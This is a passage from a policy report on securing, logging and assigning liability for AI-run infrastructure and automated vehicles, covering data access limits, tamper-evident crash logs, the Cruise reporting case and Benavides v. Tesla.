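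Altered controllers can also mislead the people supervising them. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a July 22 CISA warning that hackers had changed controllers' software in ways that could let equipment become unsafe without alerting staff. Both the AI recommending an action and the supervisor approving it may then be relying on false readings. An independent limit with its own sensor would still work if the intruder could not reach it.

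### Commands that every boundary lets through

Segmentation cannot stop a harmful command from an account authorized to send it. If an engineer with access to the dosing system decides to poison the water, or an intruder steals that engineer's login, the firewall will let the command through. Requiring two people to approve dangerous changes would help, as long as the second person checks each one.

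The passage between the AI and the pumps also cannot correct a bad command that the rules permit. If the AI at the water plant is allowed to set pump speeds and chooses 75% just as morning demand peaks, the passage will correctly let the command through, and the homes on the hill will lose pressure.

In 2021, someone changed the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. An employee noticed and quickly changed it back. Officials first blamed a hacker, but the former city manager later said that an employee had probably done it by mistake. A better firewall might have stopped a hacker, but not an employee's mistake. A separate controller that limited the setting to 200 parts per million would have rejected the command in either case.

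But the same limit would have allowed a dose of 180 on a day when the water needed 100. To catch that error, the plant would need a sensor that measures the treated water before it leaves, or an employee who knows what the dose should be.

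## Limiting who can see and use operational data

Even a read-only feed can show an intruder when a plant runs short of water or which pump it cannot run without. An organisation therefore has to decide who may see its data, for what purpose, and when to delete it.

Some misuse begins with stolen data. An attacker who has a water plant's diagrams can work out which pump to stop and which alarm to disable first, and a stalker who has a car's location history can find out where the owner sleeps.

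Other misuse comes from people who already hold the data and find a new use for it. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) describes a media investigation into an Israeli surveillance system that ran on Microsoft's cloud and held millions of recorded phone calls. Sources in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, said the authorities had used the recordings alongside AI targeting tools to identify bombing targets in Gaza.

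### Old drawings and passing readings

CISA and its partner agencies warn that engineering data, including network diagrams, equipment lists, schematics and safety documents, keeps its value to attackers. A pipe drawing from 2016 is probably still mostly right, because utilities rarely move their pipes. A company whose drawings are stolen cannot rearrange the plant the way it would change a stolen password.

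A single pressure reading loses much of its value after a few days, but a year of readings stays useful because it shows when the reservoir runs low and how staff respond. The agencies caution that collecting such data in one place creates a risk, since an attacker could use it to plan more precise damage.

Training an AI on readings can also preserve information after the readings are deleted. A power utility might train a model on hourly electricity use and delete the readings after 90 days. The model could still predict that a certain factory uses almost no power on Sunday nights, because the numbers that make up the model retain that pattern. A burglar could use that prediction to work out when the building is empty.

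Language models can also store exact text from their training data. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model, by prompting it repeatedly. A model trained on plant manuals might reproduce a shutdown sequence in the same way.

A utility should restrict a model as tightly as the data it learned from, and retrain it when that data expires. It is safer to leave diagrams out of training. The AI can instead look up a diagram when someone asks about it, after checking that the person is allowed to see it.

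### From classification to deletion

A fictional company runs 500 robotaxis and has 200,000 registered passengers. Each car makes an average of one trip an hour, day and night, so the fleet makes 12,000 trips a day. The company has kept a record of every trip for two years, about 8.8 million in all.

It first classifies its data by how much harm a stranger could do with it and for how long. Fault codes are fairly harmless. Trip histories stay sensitive for years because they show where people live, and most people do not move often. Diagrams of the cars' internal networks also stay sensitive for years.

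Next, the company splits the data by purpose. The billing team needs the fare and payment details but not the route, and engineers studying batteries need temperature and charge but not the street where the car was parked. The company keeps each set of data in a separate database and replaces passengers' names with random codes, which only a few employees can match back to the names.

The company then applies least privilege to each employee and contractor, with a time limit. A mechanic, for example, can open the records of car 212 only while it is in the workshop. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's catalogue of security controls includes a duty to tell account managers, within a set period, when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs the information. Companies easily neglect this dull work, and a former employee's account may keep working for months because nobody has a reason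 to notice it.

The company also logs who opens what. CISA and its partners recommend tracking, by device and by user, the data that leaves the network. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs so nobody mistakes its queries for an employee's. If a mechanic who normally opens ten records a day requests 10,000, the system should block the download and alert someone.

Finally, each type of data gets a deletion date. If the company deleted precise trip records after 30 days, it would hold 360,000 of them instead of 8.8 million, so even a thief with full access would get 96% fewer.

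| Data | Supervisor | Maintenance firm | AI supplier | Insurer | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live location and video | 20 assigned cars, during the shift | Location of a broken-down car | None | None | One car, in an emergency |
| Trip records | Current trips only | None | Routes without names, with both ends blurred | The crash trip | With a court order |
| Passengers' contact details | None; calls go through the car | None | None | People in the crash | With a court order |
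| Stored road video | None | None | Clips with faces and number plates blurred | The crash clip | The crash clip; others with a court order |
| Fault codes and battery readings | Warnings for assigned cars | Cars in the workshop | All cars, without trip data | The crashed car | The crashed car |
| Network diagrams and software designs | None | Pages needed for the repair | Its own components | None | Through a court-appointed expert |

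### One stolen password

Before the split, every employee's account could open everything. Afterwards, a thief who steals a supervisor's password gets far less.

| What the thief can see | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 8.8 million | About 160 in an eight-hour shift |
| Passengers' contact details | 200,000 people | None |
| Live locations | 500 cars | 20 cars |
| Network diagrams | All | None |

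The 160 trips assume that 20 cars each make one trip an hour for eight hours. A thief who went unnoticed for 30 shifts could watch 4,800 trips, so the company should also require a second proof of identity at each login, such as a physical security key.

The split doesn't restrict an administrator who can change everyone's permissions. The company should have very few accounts with that power, and a second person should approve any change that opens a whole database. Programs' access also needs limits. If the billing software uses a key that opens every database, anyone who steals that key can bypass the rules for employees.

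### Volkswagen's 800,000 cars

Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, left a copy of a program's memory where outsiders could download it, and the copy contained the keys to Cariad's cloud storage, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. An anonymous whistleblower found the data, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted the company in late 2024.

Flüpke and Kreil reported in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, a talk at the club's congress, that the leak affected 807,357 electric cars. For 468,721 of them, the coordinates had six decimal places, which fixes a position to about 10 centimetres. The leak also included more than 600,000 user records with names and email addresses, and some also had home addresses and mobile numbers. The speakers showed that someone with this data could have found out who worked at Germany's intelligence agencies, who visited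 a brothel and where Hamburg's police cars went.

Cariad said it had collected the data to improve batteries and had never combined it in a way that revealed individuals' movements. That defence doesn't address the risk that a thief could have done so. Battery researchers might need to know whether a car was in Norway or Spain, but not exactly where it was parked. Cariad closed the gap within hours and knew of nobody else who had gained access.

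The official response was much slower. In *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, Złotowski (2025) asked the European Commission about one company amassing so much data. The privacy regulator in Lower Saxony, where Cariad has its headquarters, does not appear to have announced a penalty for the leak. LfD Niedersachsen's *Bußgelder in Höhe von 705.000 Euro nach DSGVO in Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the regulator's fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, totalled about €705,000 for 2025.

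### When the company sells the data itself

Operational data can reach outsiders without a hack. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that General Motors collected and sold precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles without proper consent. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) explains that the data showed how often people sped or braked hard. Data brokers could sell it to insurers, who could use it to charge some drivers more.

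The FTC's final order bans GM from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it.

Once the ban ends, GM may sell to such agencies again if drivers agree. Consent is a weak safeguard if the company hides the request in a long enrolment screen, and the FTC had accused GM of using a misleading one. Passwords and permissions would not have prevented these sales, because GM approved them. Someone outside the sales team has to be able to refuse a new use of the data.

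### What a supplier may keep

A company that sends data to an AI supplier loses direct control over it, so the contract has to limit what the supplier can do with it. CISA and its partners suggest specifying where the supplier stores the data and how it transmits and encrypts it. Plant owners may also want to forbid the supplier from training AI on their data. For the robotaxi company, the contract might allow the supplier to use road video to improve this fleet's software but not to build a product for someone else. It should also require the supplier to delete the video and any copies when the contract ends.

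In Europe, failing to agree such terms can be expensive. In 2022 the Lower Saxony regulator fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a camera-equipped car that a service provider had driven to test a driver-assistance system. Austrian police had stopped the car near Salzburg, according to Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022). The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists Article 28, which requires a contract with anyone who processes personal data on a company's behalf, among the provisions in the case. The fine was more than the regulator collected from all its GDPR fines in 2025.

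Suppliers find it as hard to enforce their terms on customers' use of data as on their use of weapons. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, even though the Associated Press had reported that Israel's military checked intercepted calls against its AI targeting systems (SecurityWeek carried the story). In September, after The Guardian published an investigation, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

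Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' content, and it kept that promise during the review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explains that the company relied on its own business records and that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not get. A supplier that does not read its customers' content will usually learn of a breach from someone else, after the harm is done. An independent auditor with the right to inspect would help, but few armed forces would accept one.

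### Foreign access to connected cars

The United States restricts who makes the equipment. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on cars that communicate with the outside world, because the bureau feared that China or Russia could compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars on American roads, according to its *Connected Vehicles*.

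From model year 2027, manufacturers may not import or sell cars whose communication or self-driving software comes from companies with sufficient links to either country. The ban on importing communication hardware starts with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year. Importers and manufacturers must submit annual declarations that they comply, due at least 60 days before the first import (DLA Piper, 2026). The bureau has since issued three general authorisations that let importers do certain things without individual permission (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*).

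The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds. BIS said it would deal with trucks and buses separately because their supply chains are more complex. The rule therefore leaves out some of the vehicles whose movement data would be most useful to an enemy, such as trucks carrying military supplies.

A car with an entirely American modem can still expose its owner if the manufacturer sells the data. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has described how hostile actors could use data from brokers to identify and harm military personnel and their families. Since April 2025, a separate Justice Department rule has prohibited selling China, Russia and four other countries location data that is accurate to within 1,000 metres and covers more than 1,000 American devices. Neither rule would have prevented the Volkswagen leak, in which a German company failed to protect its own storage.

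### Who can open military targeting data

Armed forces have long divided secrets so that each person sees only the part they need, a practice called compartmentation. Targeting software works against this because it is most useful when it combines all the information.

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and US forces use to find targets and plan strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, one command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS estimates it now has about 80,000. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Maven combines data of different classification levels.

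The Marine Corps bought unlimited access to the Maven Smart System for a long list of commands, including those that run training and bases. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) allows everyone in those commands with an account on the military's secret network to have a Maven account, subject to a manual review. An account may not give access to every source. But the public documents do not explain how finely the permissions divide the data, so an outsider cannot tell whether a supply clerk could open a target file.

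Anduril was building a new battlefield network for the Army with Palantir and others. In a September 2025 memo about an early version, an Army technology official reported that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that no log tracked what they did. "We cannot control who sees what," the official wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Anduril replied that it had dealt with the problems and the memo was out of date. Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities, and the Army's chief information officer said the review had helped reduce the risks.

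The Army adopted a common data system for the network in June 2026, but *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) does not mention access controls. The companies may well have fixed the faults. Still, anyone investigating a strike planned using the early version would have had no record of who had viewed the target data.

The Pentagon hopes to solve this with data-centric security, which protects each piece of data rather than only the network around it. A label on a report might let British officers read it but hide its source. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the Pentagon had no standard, repeatable process for assessing the risks of this approach and authorising its use on networks shared with allies.

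### Do access limits reduce misuse?

The Volkswagen leak allows an unusually direct comparison of precise and coarse location data, because the same keys opened both. For 338,636 of the cars, the stored coordinates had only one decimal place, which gives a position to within about 10 kilometres. A thief could have learned only roughly which town those cars' drivers were in, but could have followed the drivers of the other 468,721 cars to their front doors. Removing five digits protected 42% of the cars from precise tracking, at almost no cost.

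This is good evidence that storing less detail makes a leak less harmful. There is much less evidence on how often access limits prevent misuse, because companies rarely publish the attempts they block and nobody can count undiscovered thefts. Access limits also do little to stop misuse by people who are entitled to see the data, or to stop a company from selling it. They are worth having mainly because they limit how much a single account can leak, for example to 160 trips instead of 8.8 million.

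### Poorer models, slower help and missing evidence

Blurring faces in road video makes it harder for driving software to detect whether a pedestrian has seen the car. Rough coordinates make it hard to identify a junction where cars keep braking for no reason. A robotaxi company could reduce both problems by giving its AI supplier unblurred video of that junction and its exact location, without the passenger's name or the rest of the route.

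Limits on access can also cause delays. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* reports that US Central Command credited better data sharing and processing with a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. GAO also found that overly restrictive classification significantly hinders sharing. Speed is a military advantage, but the tenfold figure does not measure how many of those targets were correct.

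Robotaxi staff need emergency access, as plant engineers do. If a car catches fire while its assigned supervisor is away from the desk, a colleague must be able to view the car's camera feed immediately. The company could let any supervisor on duty do this after giving a reason, and have a manager review each case the next morning. If staff use this exception every day, the normal permissions are probably too narrow.

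Deletion creates a harder problem for injured people, who may need the data as evidence. An adult in England usually has three years to start a personal injury claim. But if a passenger discovered after six weeks that a hard stop had damaged her neck, the company would already have properly deleted the video after 30 days.

The usual way to limit access is to keep a sealed copy of the data. When a car detects a collision or a very hard stop, or a passenger complains, the car saves an encrypted recording. An independent custodian, such as a specialist records firm, stores it. The company, the custodian and the regulator each hold a key, and any two keys together can open the recording. Someone who steals one key therefore cannot open it, and the company cannot block an investigation by withholding its own.

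Sealing still depends on somebody recognising the incident in time. The company could seal every trip for three years, but the custodian would then hold about 13 million recordings, and anyone who obtained two keys could open them all. The better compromise for most fleets is to seal only the incidents and keep ordinary video for at least 90 days, so that passengers have time to complain.

The custodian also has to be independent in practice, which is doubtful if the robotaxi company is its only client. The car should send the recording straight to the custodian. The dispute over whether Cruise showed California regulators its whole crash video would have been much easier to settle if someone else had held a copy.

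## Keeping records that show who was in control

A sealed recording helps an investigator only if it holds the right information. Suppose homes on a hill lose water pressure because an AI-run pump slowed down. The investigator needs to know which version of the AI's software was running, what the sensors reported and what speed the AI chose. She also needs to know which warnings appeared on the supervisor's screen, what he did about them, and whose identity was attached to the command sent to the pump.

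A gap in any of these records can shift the blame. Without the software version, nobody can tell whether the supplier's update the night before caused the problem. Without a record of what the screen showed, the supervisor cannot prove that no alarm appeared.

A log can easily fail to show who gave a command, because a whole shift may share one login and a hastily installed AI may use it too. The AI's command to slow the pump then looks like the supervisor's. CISA and its partner agencies recommend giving an AI its own identity in the log, which would prevent this confusion. In their example, the log also records timestamps, inputs and outputs for later analysis. If a supervisor must approve each change, the log should name both the AI that proposed it and the person who approved it. The agencies concede that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce.

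### What a self-driving car has to record

Rules for cars are more specific. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, publishes UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping. The version in force since January 2023 requires every car with the feature to have a data storage system, and the feature may not switch on unless that system is working.

The car must record when the feature starts and stops, each request to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. It also records reasons, such as whether the person switched the feature off with the off button, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. But the regulation does not require the car to keep its camera footage.

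Newer rules require more. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require data storage and continuous monitoring and reporting of the vehicles' performance. The UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* (DSSAD refers to the data storage system) adds exits from the operating limits to the list of events to record, and calls for detailed readings of the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. GlobalAutoRegs notes that an expert group agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

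Part of this package, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

### Seventeen seconds on a motorway

The hypothetical motorway crash shows what such a log can prove. Suppose a van hides the parked truck until two seconds before impact, and the car gives the driver ten seconds to take over.

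| Time | Event | Must Regulation No. 157's log include it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:31 | The person switches on self-driving and starts reading | Yes, the switch-on |
| 14:07:00 | The car's camera detects a roadworks sign | No |
| 14:07:09 | The car asks the person to take over, with a light and a chime | Yes, with the reason |
| 14:07:12 | The person looks up | No |
| 14:07:13 | The seat vibrates and the warning gets louder | No |
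| 14:07:15 | The person grips the wheel and steers, which switches the system off | Yes, with the reason |
| 14:07:17 | The car hits the truck | Yes |

The person responded in six seconds, within the ten allowed, but the car had requested the handover nine seconds after detecting the sign. The regulation requires the car to make this request as soon as it detects an unplanned event that calls for a handover, so the delay looks like a breach, although the manufacturer could argue that a sign is not yet an obstacle. If the car had made the request at 14:07:00 and the person had taken the same six seconds, they would have had 11 seconds to slow down instead of two.

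Suppose the record includes the request but not its time. The manufacturer could claim that the car issued the request as soon as it detected the sign. The person would appear to have ignored the warning for 15 seconds, five more than allowed, and under the British rules could lose their immunity from prosecution. If the whole entry were missing, they would appear to have grabbed the wheel of a car that was driving normally.

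Sensor records would settle the argument, but the newly required images might not. Images that began seven seconds before the crash would start at 14:07:10. Even if the takeover request triggered its own recording, the images would start at 14:07:02, after the car first detected the sign. A manufacturer that wants to prove its car requested a takeover promptly should save the preceding 30 seconds of images.

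*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that a record showing the system in control would make the authorised self-driving entity liable instead of the user-in-charge. Recording who was in control at impact is enough if the system is still driving then. In this case, the person had been driving for two seconds, so that record would suggest they were liable, even though a user-in-charge's immunity under British law can continue after they take over. Greenberg Traurig reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of the liability risk in such handovers.

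The regulation allows a recorded time to be wrong by up to a second. Two entries from the same clock probably share the error, so the six-second response time is fairly reliable. Comparing times in the car's log with those on a remote assistant's computer is riskier because the clocks may have different errors, so a fleet company should synchronise the two clocks.

### Reporting a crash in the United States

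The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report a serious crash within five calendar days of learning of it. The original order required a report within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021).

A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, a crash is also serious if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report many less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month, but they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that only damages property.

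The duty to report applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if someone tried to switch it on. The manufacturer in the motorway example must therefore report the crash even though the system switched off two seconds before impact. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

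NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the crash narrative. An outsider would most want to read these fields after a failed handover. The form also asks whether vehicle data is available but does not require the company to attach the log. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different values.

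An earlier version of the order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The amended order runs for three years from April 2025. A 2026 Department of Transportation filing still describes the duty as current.

### What Cruise left out

A company can have a good recording of a crash and still mislead its regulators, as Cruise did after one of its driverless cars stopped and then dragged a pedestrian on October 2, 2023. Engineers Cruise later hired found that the car started moving again because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over.

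Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting officials. They played the video but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the footage up to the first stop, learned of the rest from another agency, and received the full video ten days later. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise hired concluded that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing the video clearly, and that staff had relied on the video to inform officials of the dragging instead of telling them about it.

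The written reports are less open to dispute. Under the rules at the time, Cruise had to send NHTSA a first report within a day and an update after ten days, and neither report mentioned the dragging.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
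| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in 2024, with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in 2024, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had funded with billions. Losing the permits did far more damage, because it took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. Today's five-day deadline would not have prevented the omission, since Cruise already knew what it was leaving out.

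### Altered, overwritten and burnt records

The Cruise video survived intact, but other evidence may not. Regulation No. 157 requires protection against manipulation, such as a tamper-resistant design. A company can add a hash chain, in which a computer reduces each log entry to a short code (a hash) and stores that hash in the next entry. If someone later changes a recorded time from 14:07:09 to 14:07:00, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

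Whoever holds the whole log could still alter an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent this, the car could send its newest hash to an outside body every minute. The outside body could not read the log from the hash, but could later use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the entries covered by it.

Ordinary use also destroys evidence, because new entries replace the oldest ones when the car's storage is full. UN experts have considered requiring space for 2,500 entries, on the basis that this covers six months of use at about 14 entries a day. A robotaxi that produced 100 a day would fill that space in 25 days. After a crash, the company should copy the log before anyone drives the car again.

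The data must survive a severe impact, but protecting it from fire is harder. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that a UN working group left the question of fire-resistant storage unresolved in February 2026, and that the Netherlands proposed more work on it in November. Until regulators agree on a standard, the obvious protection is to send a copy of the log off the car.

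That copy usually goes to the manufacturer, which may then hold the evidence in a lawsuit against it. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal Autopilot crash, accused Tesla of withholding crash data. The draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require companies to make the data retrievable through a publicly available standard, whether it is stored on the car or elsewhere. A claimant's expert could then read the data without the manufacturer's software, but would still need the manufacturer to release anything stored on its servers.

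### Why did the AI do that?

A complete log may show that an AI slowed a pump without showing why. Some tools estimate which inputs mattered most to a decision, but CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial equipment. Asking a language model to explain its decision is even less reliable, because the explanation is another output and may not reflect how the model reached the decision.

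Replaying the decision is usually more informative. An investigator loads the same version of the AI into a simulator, feeds it the recorded readings and checks that it slows the pump again. She then changes one reading at a time. If correcting a single pressure reading makes the AI run the pump normally, a faulty sensor is a likely cause, though she must still ask why one bad sensor could slow the pump.

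An AI's decision can be rerun from the log only if the supplier has kept the version of the software that made it. If the AI uses randomness, the log must also record the random values or the setting that generated them. The plant's contract should require the supplier to keep every version it has released for as long as people can sue.

### When the log of an attack is secret

Armed forces ask for traceability too, but mostly for their own staff. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, its personnel should be able to audit a system's methods, data sources and documentation. That would help an officer decide whether to trust a weapon, but it gives an injured civilian no right to find out what happened in a particular strike.

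The Senate's draft defence bill would require a weapon to record the data and logic behind its target selection. An enemy could learn from such a log how to disguise a tank, so the military has good reason to classify it. An investigator with clearance could still read it, but victims, journalists and foreign courts might see only a summary written by the force that carried out the attack.

Secrecy can also hide ordinary carelessness. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia and killed nine people, including three civilian engineers. Their widows sued, but the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing military secrets. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. One engineer's daughter obtained a declassified copy in 2000. It described maintenance failures, and the families argued that it contained no real secrets. A federal appeals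 court later rejected their claim that the government had defrauded the Supreme Court.

An armed force could reduce this problem by separating the times in a log from the sensor data. If it published that a weapon proposed a target at 03:14:09 and an officer approved it at 03:14:11, readers would learn that the officer had two seconds to decide, but little about how the weapon recognises tanks. The force could also give hashes of the secret files to an inspector outside the chain of command, who could later check whether anyone had changed the files.

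### Who should hold the evidence?

Privacy is a serious objection to keeping detailed logs, as the Volkswagen leak showed. UN Regulation No. 160 covers the older event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash. The data exclude the date, time, location, driver information and vehicle identification number, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. This makes it harder to track a driver, but also harder to prove that a recording belongs to a particular crash.

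Regulation No. 157 offers a useful compromise by letting countries require that data from the final 30 seconds before a crash give times relative to the crash instead of the date and clock time. In the motorway example, the log would show a request eight seconds before the crash and a switch-off two seconds before it. The six-second response would be clear without revealing when or where the person had been driving.

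Manufacturers also worry about trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for software and raw sensor data, which could show a competitor how the car recognises a pedestrian, but weak for a list of times and warnings. After a serious crash, the car should therefore automatically send that list to an independent custodian, who would let both sides read it. The manufacturer could keep the other data if it gave the custodian a hash of it and let a court-appointed expert examine it under a duty of confidence.

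A hash cannot stop a manufacturer from deleting the data or refusing to produce it. EU product liability law lets courts order disclosure, and courts should also be able to presume that data a manufacturer has destroyed would have supported the injured person. Having an independent party hold the data would cost money, but it would also protect a carmaker whose car gave a proper warning. If the person behind the wheel claimed there was no warning, the carmaker could produce a log it could not have changed.

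## Paying for harm after an automated vehicle crashes

Someone hurt in a crash may need money for surgery and care long before anyone finishes examining the car's log. A claims handler or court must decide who was legally the driver, whether anyone was careless and whether the vehicle was defective. It must then decide who pays first and who can recover that money from someone else. Most countries leave these questions to ordinary fault and product law. Britain and part of Shanghai specify in advance who pays first, so that victims don't have to wait while companies dispute liability.

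### Who was driving?

At Level 2, the law usually treats the person behind the wheel as the driver, even while the system is steering. The driver can also override the system. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

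At Level 4, nobody in the car is driving, so the victim makes a claim against a company. Greenberg Traurig says the victim could sue the vehicle's manufacturer, the supplier of the driving system or whoever operates the vehicle remotely.

Fault is harder to assign at Level 3 because control can pass from the car to the person seconds before impact. In the hypothetical motorway crash, the person was driving when the car hit the truck, but the car's alert to take over had come late. A civil court can find both the person and the manufacturer at fault and divide the blame between them.

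China is considering a simpler test for traffic violations. Under a draft law published in August 2026, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a violation if the self-driving function was active, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The manufacturer would have to prove any claim that the function had nothing to do with the violation. But the draft leaves compensation largely to other laws. *自动驾驶将正式入法* (安, 2026) quotes the law professor Zheng Fei, who points out that the draft also doesn't settle who is responsible when a danger arises while the system is driving and the crash happens after a person takes over.

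### Was anyone careless?

A driver who looks at a phone while using a Level 2 system is plainly careless. An operating company may be careless too, for instance by skipping brake inspections or scheduling too few remote staff.

The software's driving is harder to judge, because negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person. Some scholars propose a "reasonable computer driver" standard, although Greenberg Traurig notes that legislatures have not adopted it. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist whom almost any attentive driver would have seen. Under one version of this standard, the cyclist could simply show that the car drove worse than a competent driver, whereas ordinary law might require her to pay an expert to find the flaw in the software.

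The injured person's own carelessness can also reduce or defeat a claim. Since March 2023, Florida has barred most negligence claims by people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries. A driver two-thirds at fault would probably recover nothing from the carmaker there, while a pedestrian hit by the same car could still claim.

### Was the car defective?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that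 alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous.

Under both tests, courts judge the car by what engineers knew when the manufacturer built it. The manufacturer may also be liable for poor warnings, but it has no duty to warn of obvious dangers.

Foreseeability matters a great deal for driver assistance because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, and carmakers know it. A court can therefore ask what the manufacturer did about this inattention, even if the manual told drivers to keep watching the road.

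### The crash in Key Largo

A jury applied these rules in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

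Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes other mistakes McGee made. He was pressing the accelerator on a road with a 45 mph speed limit. It was a two-lane county road, and Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic.

McGee had also ignored many warnings to pay attention. A driver who kept ignoring them received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had owned the car for only three months but had already collected 23 strikeouts, the last of them on the day he crashed.

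He settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported.

### Why supervision did not protect Tesla

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective despite McGee's recklessness, because drivers could switch it on where Tesla had not designed it to work and because it arguably did too little to make sure they were watching. For years Tesla had checked attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, and some owners defeated the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

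Autopilot's design relied on driver supervision, so the jury could examine how well the car ensured that drivers supervised it. The driver's duty to watch the road does not cancel the manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product. If both fail in their duties, both failures can contribute to the same crash, and a jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault.

Tesla's publicity weakened its defence that it had warned drivers. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Marquette University Law School notes that the footage later turned out to be staged. Benavides and Angulo also differed from the victims in earlier cases because they had not bought the car, read its manual or agreed to supervise it. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot concerned a driver who had been drinking, and the jury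 cleared Tesla.

At trial the plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had a geofence to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They could point out that the car's system had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

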